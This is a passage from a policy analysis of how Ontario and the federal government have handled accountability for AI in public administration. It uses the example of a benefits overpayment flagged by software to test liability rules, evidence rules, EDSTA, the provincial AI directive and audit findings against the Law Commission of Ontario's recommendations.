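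A cabinet decision to use software to find overpayments would probably be core policy, while a team's failure to check how employers date their payroll records looks operational. The cut-off score of 70 is harder to classify because a manager might set it as a technical detail, but it also determines how many files clerks must read and so how much the program costs.

Ontario's Crown Liability and Proceedings Act, 2019, makes the line less certain. It bars negligence claims over good-faith decisions on "policy matters". *Law Commission of Ontario AI report demands government accountability*, a news report on the LCO's recommendations, explains that this immunity extends to how the government carries out policy decisions. A broad reading could protect even the failure to check payroll dates. In Recommendation 16, the LCO says the province should not use the Act to block negligence claims over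 developing, implementing, deploying or relying on AI. Many of the errors that harm people occur at those stages. But the recommendation does not expressly call for amending the Act, and a government could abandon a policy of restraint once someone sued it.

In *Francis v. Ontario* (2021), a class action over solitary confinement in provincial jails, Ontario's Court of Appeal had already declined to give the Act its broadest reading. It upheld a finding of negligence and treated the failings as operational. The ruling helps the recipient, but the case did not involve software, and the LCO still thought a year later that the Act raised questions.

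Someone who wanted to sue for misfeasance in public office, as the Robodebt claimants eventually did, would also need a court's permission under the Act, and could not compel the government to produce documents before getting it. The Court of Appeal upheld this requirement in *Poorkid Investments v. Ontario* (2023).

### Proof, secrecy and cost

Even without immunity, the recipient would have to show what went wrong inside the software. The LCO warns that black-box systems could create "burdensome and potentially impossible evidentiary thresholds". "Accountable AI" lists what she might have to investigate, including whether the training data are accurate, whether the system weighs its variables appropriately, whether the code reflects complex government policies and whether anyone tested it properly. Each question could require an expert, and hiring one over $600 would not make sense. A class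 action could spread the cost, but only if a law firm thought the combined claims were worth the risk.

Courts could lighten the burden by judging the ministry's conduct without reconstructing each score. The British Columbia Law Institute's *Report on Artificial Intelligence and Civil Liability* discusses how courts could set the standard of care in light of good practice in developing and deploying AI. The recipient might then only have to show that the ministry had skipped a standard test of its payroll data, though she would still have to link that failure to her loss.

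The software's supplier might also ask the court to seal its evidence. The LCO thinks the existing law on confidentiality and sealing orders is probably adequate, but it expects blanket sealing or redaction to cause problems and suggests other arrangements may be better. For example, a judge could let the recipient's expert inspect the weights if the expert promises to keep them secret.

The recommendations here are modest compared with the problem. Recommendations 15 and 17 to 19 are mainly for monitoring and training, apart from a possible working group on AI in the justice system. Some federal training material now exists. *Canadian Judicial Council releases AI and digital evidence guidelines* (Mach, 2026) describes updated guidance for judges on AI tools and deepfakes. But none of the 19 recommendations includes funding for lawyers or experts.

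### Ontario's rules on AI evidence

In 2022 the LCO thought Ontario's Rules of Civil Procedure could probably handle AI disputes, and suggested considering new rules as the law developed. In July 2025 the Civil Rules Committee's AI subcommittee, chaired by Justice Peter Lauwers, released proposals that would require a party relying on AI-generated evidence to identify the software and the categories of its training data, and to show that the output was valid and reliable. Other proposals would define AI, address possible fabrications and set a test for AI output used in place of expert testimony. A Toronto lawyers' organisation raised concerns about overlap with existing guidelines and a wider reform of civil procedure, according to Law Times' *Toronto lawyers' org questions need for proposed Ontario civil rules changes*.

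In its *Consultation on proposals for Rules of Civil Procedure* (2025), the Law Commission of Ontario (LCO) supported the proposals but wanted them to do more for weaker parties. It objected that the proposed definition, which covered technologies that "replicate human intelligence", could leave out simpler systems such as risk assessments. The LCO asked for disclosure early enough for an opponent to find an expert, a power to order further information, and a rule requiring courts to consider the effect on access to justice. It warned that a litigant without money might be unable to challenge the other side's AI evidence or defend their own.

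Bias became the main disagreement. In *AI and Bias*, Lindsay (2025) recounts that at a meeting that October, Lauwers called bias too complex to put in a rule, since all AI contains some bias and nobody agrees how to measure it. Lindsay replied that there is no agreed test of validity or reliability either, yet the draft rules required proof of both. This is a good answer, and her proposal for a bias audit whenever a party or the court requires one is workable.

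The committee has since moved towards her position. Wilbur's (2026) *Ontario to formalize civil procedure rules on AI-generated evidence* reports that by November 2026 it had sent the Attorney General what Lauwers called a "seriously amended set of rules", and that he expected revised text that month. Under the amended proposal, a court may require a party to disclose the AI system, its training data, inputs and prompts, and evidence that it is valid and reliable. Sampling bias and discrimination are priority concerns. Courts would presume undisclosed AI-generated material to be inadmissible. However, the new version lets the judge decide whether parties must disclose the basic facts about a system, which the 2025 draft required them to do, and someone without a lawyer may not know to ask. A narrower change is further along. According to the Ontario Bar Association's *Amendments to Rules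 of Civil Procedure (O. Reg. 275/26)*, a regulation filed in August 2026 requires parties and expert witnesses to certify the accuracy of their quotations.

The AI evidence rules would help the benefits recipient only a little. If the province offered her score in court as proof that she hid income, she could ask the judge to order disclosure about the training data and possible bias. But the ministry could rely on the payroll record and the clerk's decision and never mention the score. The rules also would not govern the Social Benefits Tribunal, where a dispute over $600 would most likely end. And if she sued and her own expert used AI to look for discrimination, the disclosure requirements could apply to her.

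The wider reform of civil procedure could affect the recipient more. Parties to a lawsuit must currently disclose relevant documents. Wilbur explains that in December 2025 a working group proposed limiting this to the documents they rely on and those they know the other side would need. The group also proposed limiting oral questioning before trial to about three hours in most cases. The recipient would then depend on the ministry to recognise that she needed, for instance, an internal test showing that the software misread payroll dates. The reform may never happen. Semple (2026), in *Reforming the Rules of Civil Procedure in Ontario*, asked on 30 November whether it "will end with a whimper". If the reform fails, she would keep the broader right to the ministry's documents.

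## What Ontario and the federal government did afterwards

Ontario acted on several of the LCO's recommendations after June 2022, mostly through internal policy, but there is little evidence that the LCO's report was the reason. The province had started its Trustworthy AI Framework a year before the report appeared. Its 2024 directive on AI, which comes closest to what the LCO wanted, does not mention the LCO. According to *Ontario's Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence (AI) Framework*, the directive's principles "complement the Canadian federal principles", so any resemblance to the LCO's recommendations may only mean that Ontario and the LCO both borrowed from the federal government. Bill 194 is a better test of the LCO's influence, because the LCO sent legislators the exact wording it wanted.

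### Bill 194 and the LCO's ten proposals

The Ontario government introduced Bill 194 on 13 May 2024, according to the law firm Blakes. The bill amended the province's freedom of information and privacy statute and created the Enhancing Digital Security and Trust Act, 2024 (EDSTA), which deals with cyber security, AI and children's digital information. The LCO responded to a government consultation in June. On 15 November it sent a legislative committee its *Submission To Government of Ontario Bill 194 Consultations* (2024), which made ten proposals and drafted amendments for the first seven. The bill passed third reading and received royal assent ten days later, according to Fasken's *Ontario's Public Sector Cyber Security Legislation Receives Royal Assent* (2024).

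| | What the LCO proposed | What the Act contains |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A preamble that commits the province to human rights and procedural fairness | A preamble that mentions privacy but neither of these |
| 2 | Coverage of police, courts, tribunals and every public body that uses AI | Duties only for the bodies and circumstances that regulations name |
| 3 | A public register, and notice to people subject to AI-aided decisions | A duty to inform the public, with the content left to regulations |
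| 4 | A standard accountability framework with an impact assessment | A duty on each body to develop its own framework under the regulations |
| 5 | Risk categories, independent audits and steps to reduce bias | A duty to take whatever steps regulations set |
| 6 | An AI commissioner appointed by the legislature, and a responsible official for each system | Neither |
| 7 | A public review within two years | No review |
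| 8 | Consultation on which uses to ban or restrict | A power to ban uses by regulation |
| 9 | No exemption for high-risk systems already in use | No rule on existing systems |
| 10 | Early work on the main regulations, with public participation | No timetable or duty to consult |

Legislators adopted none of the seven drafted amendments. The law firm Dentons found only one notable difference between the first draft and the final Act, an exemption for the Legislative Assembly. The wording of the amendments arrived very late, but the LCO had already made its case in June, so lack of time does not explain the result.

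"Accountable AI" made a strong argument for compulsory disclosure. In June 2024, Ontario's voluntary catalogue of algorithms still listed the same eight tools as in 2021, and it is hard to believe that no ministry had adopted another in three years.

The LCO's argument about police was weaker. EDSTA takes most of its list of public bodies from two privacy statutes, which the LCO read as excluding police services, courts and tribunals. But the municipal privacy statute names police service boards, and the provincial one covers ministries, including the one responsible for the Ontario Provincial Police. The government therefore seems able to regulate police use of AI under EDSTA, though courts do appear to fall outside the Act.

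### What EDSTA's AI sections do

Ontario's *Enhancing Digital Security and Trust Act, 2024* deals with AI in sections 5 to 8. Section 5 requires a public body to tell the public about its use of AI, set up an accountability framework, manage risks, meet any further requirements and avoid prohibited uses. Section 6 requires it to disclose information and to have a person oversee the AI system. Sections 7 and 8 let the government make regulations and technical standards. The Act could cover ministries, provincial agencies, municipalities, school boards and children's aid societies, but the duties in sections 5 and 6 apply only to the bodies, and in the circumstances, that a regulation specifies. Regulations would also define what each duty involves.

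The Act defines an AI system as one that "infers from the input it receives" to produce predictions, recommendations, decisions or other outputs. This would cover the benefits software, which uses patterns from past investigations. It might not cover Robodebt, because averaging income involves little or no inference. The government could close this gap by adding other systems by regulation, but someone would first have to notice that a simple formula was dangerous.

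Two of the Act's provisions would limit its value to the shift worker. Suppose a regulation required the ministry to publish an entry about its software, and the ministry never did. Under section 13, the breach would not invalidate the decision to demand $600 from her. Under section 12, the Act and its regulations create no duty of care that she could rely on in a negligence claim. She would keep her arguments under existing law, but the Act would add little to them. The LCO had warned in 2022 that regulation typically leaves affected people in this position.

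The case for such a short statute is that rules on AI need frequent revision. The OECD's *Enhancing Digital Security and Trust Act, 2024 (Subnational* (2026), an entry in an international database of AI policies, describes enabling legislation as a "durable foundation" that lets governments refine requirements as risks and technologies change. The LCO accepts part of this argument, since its own mixed model left technical detail to regulations and directives. But it objected that the bill left most of the important decisions to regulations, which the public might have no chance to review. The need for flexibility justifies keeping a particular bias test out of a statute, but it is a poor reason to leave out who has to register a system, since that has little to do with how the technology develops.

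### In force without AI regulations

The AI sections have been in force since 29 January 2025, the date the Government of Ontario's *Order in Council 361/2025* (2025) set for sections 1 to 16. They have no binding effect until a regulation names the bodies they apply to.

The Ontario government has used the Act for other purposes. In March 2026 it made two regulations that took effect on 1 July, according to its guidance page *Enhancing Digital Security and Trust Act*. One requires hospitals, colleges, universities, school boards and children's aid societies to assess their cyber security every two years and to report critical incidents within 72 hours. The other requires school boards to give parents a plain-language notice when they share a student's personal information with an outside application. This is quite close to the individual notice that the LCO wanted for AI, so the government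 evidently can write such a rule under the Act.

It had not done so for AI by late summer. In August 2026, the Government of Ontario promised in *Using AI to better serve people in Ontario* to keep consulting on "potential requirements for the broader public sector". The OECD entry from September still describes AI regulations as something the province may or may not approve.

Patricia Kosseim, Ontario's Information and Privacy Commissioner, called the scheme an "empty shell" in April 2026. Three months earlier, her office and the Ontario Human Rights Commission had issued joint principles for public bodies, including ministries, hospitals and universities. Global News reported that the two offices called this guidance "urgent and pressing" because the regulations were unfinished. The principles ask public bodies to review the harm their AI systems do to individuals and groups, and to switch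 off systems that become unsafe. The Human Rights Commission says they complement existing provincial, federal and international principles, and Scassa thinks they fill a gap left by the province's delay. They are not binding, but a public body that ignored them would be taking a risk, because the Human Rights Commission can hold public inquiries and go to court under existing human rights law.

### The Responsible Use of AI Directive

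Ontario's ministries have binding rules on AI, though not under EDSTA. The Government of Ontario's *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Directive* took effect on 1 December 2024, six days after Bill 194 became law. Management Board of Cabinet, a committee of ministers that oversees government administration, issued it to all ministries and provincial agencies. Before using AI, a ministry must state the problem it wants to solve, decide whether AI is justified, assess the risk and apply controls proportionate to it. It must also report its uses of AI every year and help publish a list of them. If AI is involved in a decision that directly affects someone, such as their eligibility for a benefit, the ministry must disclose this and give people a way to ask about it.

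Ontario's Directive is the closest the province has come to recommendation 13, but it is much looser than the federal model. The federal Directive attaches fixed safeguards to each impact level, while Ontario's lets the ministry determine the risk level and choose the controls, and leaves further detail to operational policies. Ontario's Directive does not require ministries to publish their risk assessments. One of its principles promises "meaningful explanations of decisions", but the detailed requirements cover only information about how the government uses AI.

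The shift worker could therefore find out that software had played a part in the demand for $600, and she could ask about it. The Directive would not require the ministry to show her the score of 82 or the payroll figure behind it, and the disclosure rule "does not create a new avenue for seeking review of decisions". If a city administered her benefits and had bought the software itself, the Directive would not apply.

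### The Auditor General's findings

The Auditor General of Ontario's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government*, released in May 2026, shows how the Directive worked in its first year. By August 2025, only 1,800 of the government's 55,000 staff, about 3 percent, had completed its optional course on responsible AI. Staff had access to one approved chatbot, Microsoft Copilot Chat, but 94 percent of their generative AI use was on other popular sites. A published list of AI projects would not include this use. For example, it would not show whether a clerk had pasted the shift worker's file into a public chatbot to draft a letter.

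The finding closest to the LCO's concerns is about the Document Verification Service, which uses facial recognition to check the identity of people registering for online services. The government expects to use it for social assistance. The supplier's 2022 test involved 214 people, a group the supplier called "too small" in its own report. A 2023 test of the system's defences against fake images covered only people aged 18 to 30 and 51 to 70. The ministry did not question these limits, and at the time of the audit it had no plan to monitor bias after launch. It had also bought a proprietary product that did not show how it reached its results.

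The Auditor General concluded that the ministry had not followed the Directive, which she read as requiring tests on representative data. The Directive's published text does not explicitly require this, so the requirement seems to come from its supporting guidance. A person the system wrongly rejected would have trouble finding out what the ministry should have tested.

Procurement was another weak point. Supply Ontario, the province's purchasing agency, approved 20 suppliers of software that turns conversations between doctors and patients into medical notes. In the agency's tests, 12 of the 20 systems recorded a different drug from the one the doctor had prescribed. Accuracy was worth 4 percent of a bidder's score and bias controls 2 percent, while a presence in Ontario was worth 30 percent. Bidders needed 371 of 530 points to pass. Accuracy, bias controls and system security were together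 worth 93 points, so a bidder could have scored zero on all three and still passed. These systems do not make government decisions, but the LCO was counting on procurement to enforce standards, which a scoring scheme like this one cannot do.

The responsible ministry agreed with every recommendation addressed to it. It told the Auditor General of Ontario that it had since blocked high-risk AI websites and that the identity system's phased launch included tests with diverse users and an in-person alternative. The auditor has not yet checked these statements. If they are accurate, an outside review can change government practice even without the power to stop a system, which is somewhat more encouraging than what happened with Robodebt. But these changes took a special audit, and nobody has a continuing duty to review systems, as the proposed AI commissioner would.

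The table below compares the LCO's main recommendations with Ontario's position in late 2026.

| Recommendation | Status | What exists |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back high-risk systems until a framework is in place (1) | Not adopted | Ministries may use AI at any risk level, subject to controls they choose |
| Put the framework in legislation (2, 10) | Adopted in law, but with no AI duties in effect | EDSTA, without AI regulations |
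| A separate criminal justice framework (4) | Not adopted | A detailed LCO proposal from October 2026 |
| A public register (11) | In policy only | Published lists of AI uses for ministries and agencies |
| Public impact assessments (11) | In policy only, and in part | Risk assessments that ministries need not publish |
| Independent oversight (11) | Not adopted | No dedicated body; one special audit |
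| Guidance on prohibited uses (12) | Not adopted | A power to prohibit uses under EDSTA; the auditor found that the ministry had named none |
| A provincial directive on automated decisions (13) | In policy only | The 2024 Directive, with fewer fixed safeguards than the federal one |

### Federal measures since 2022

The federal government improved its Directive on Automated Decision-Making, which the LCO had recommended to Ontario as a model. In April 2023 it extended the Directive to decisions about its own employees. It also required departments to test models as well as data for bias, and to publish their peer reviews or a plain-language summary of them. These changes addressed two of the weaknesses identified in the Directive's third review. The government revised the Directive again in June 2025, and that November it published its first AI register, which lists more than 400 systems.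 The register is much closer to what the LCO had in mind than Ontario's old catalogue is.

None of this gave individuals a right they could enforce, and the one federal AI bill of the period would not have either. The federal government introduced the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act as part of Bill C-27 on 16 June 2022, the day the LCO released "Accountable AI". The bill died when the parliamentary session ended in January 2025. It dealt with AI in interprovincial and international trade and expressly excluded federal government institutions, so it would have covered almost none of the decisions that concerned the LCO. The LCO nevertheless listed the federal bill among "important benchmarks for public sector AI legislation" in its Bill 194 submission. That was too generous, although the bill's duties for high-impact systems might have been a useful drafting model.

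Federal policy has since moved towards AI adoption, privacy and online safety. The government released an AI strategy for the federal public service in March 2025. The LCO made a submission when Ottawa consulted on a national strategy in October 2025, and the Senate's human rights committee has begun its own study of AI. Promislow, Burns and colleagues (2026) explain in *Canada's AI for All Strategy* that the national strategy, released on 4 June 2026, treats public trust as the basis for adoption. The government also introduced a privacy bill and a bill to keep children under 16 off social media that month, according to Karadeglija (2026) in *Here's what you need to know about Ottawa's new policies*. It plans a new regulator as well, but the regulator would cover online safety and privacy, according to Global News' *How the federal government's proposed digital regulator would work* (2026).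 The Directive remains the main control on the federal government's own automated decisions.

### The 2026 report on criminal justice

The LCO had asked in recommendation 4 for a separate framework for AI in criminal justice. It set out its own version on 22 October 2026 in *AI in Criminal Justice* (Law Commission of Ontario, 2026), which makes 29 recommendations. More than 1,400 people contributed to the consultations, according to CBA National's *Why Canada needs AI regulation in criminal justice* (2026). The same article reports that prosecutors in Canada may already use approved prompts in Microsoft Copilot to draft legal memos and that courts have used AI to help write judgments. *Law Commission pitches laws, frameworks for AI use in criminal justice* (So, 2026) quotes the LCO's finding that no Canadian government has enacted laws or regulations on the use of AI by police or criminal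 courts.

The LCO wants Ontario to amend EDSTA or pass a companion law. Much of what it proposes was already in the 2022 report, including a public register, impact assessments, risk categories and continuing audits. The oversight proposals are more specific than in 2022. The LCO recommends a dedicated supervisory body and, until one exists, extra duties for bodies such as the Inspector General of Policing. Police services would have to report their use of AI, and the public would get an annual report on it. This interim arrangement is sensible because it does not depend on the province creating a new institution, which it declined to do in 2024.

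The LCO has also become less willing to let judges develop the law of evidence case by case. In 2024 one of its representatives told Law360 that relying on judges alone would cause problems because criminal cases can be "narrowed to a set of technical facts". The immigration rulings on Chinook support this concern. The 2026 report calls for a joint federal and provincial committee to draft rules on AI evidence, since Parliament makes the law of criminal procedure and the provinces run most of the courts.

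Unlike the 2022 report, the new one recommends funding to help people contest AI. According to So, the LCO wants the province to increase funding for Legal Aid Ontario so that defence lawyers can respond to AI evidence. Legal Aid Ontario would also set up a centre to train lawyers, research the technology and support test cases. A defendant identified by facial recognition could then get expert help, but the shift worker with $600 at stake before a benefits tribunal would still have to find her own.
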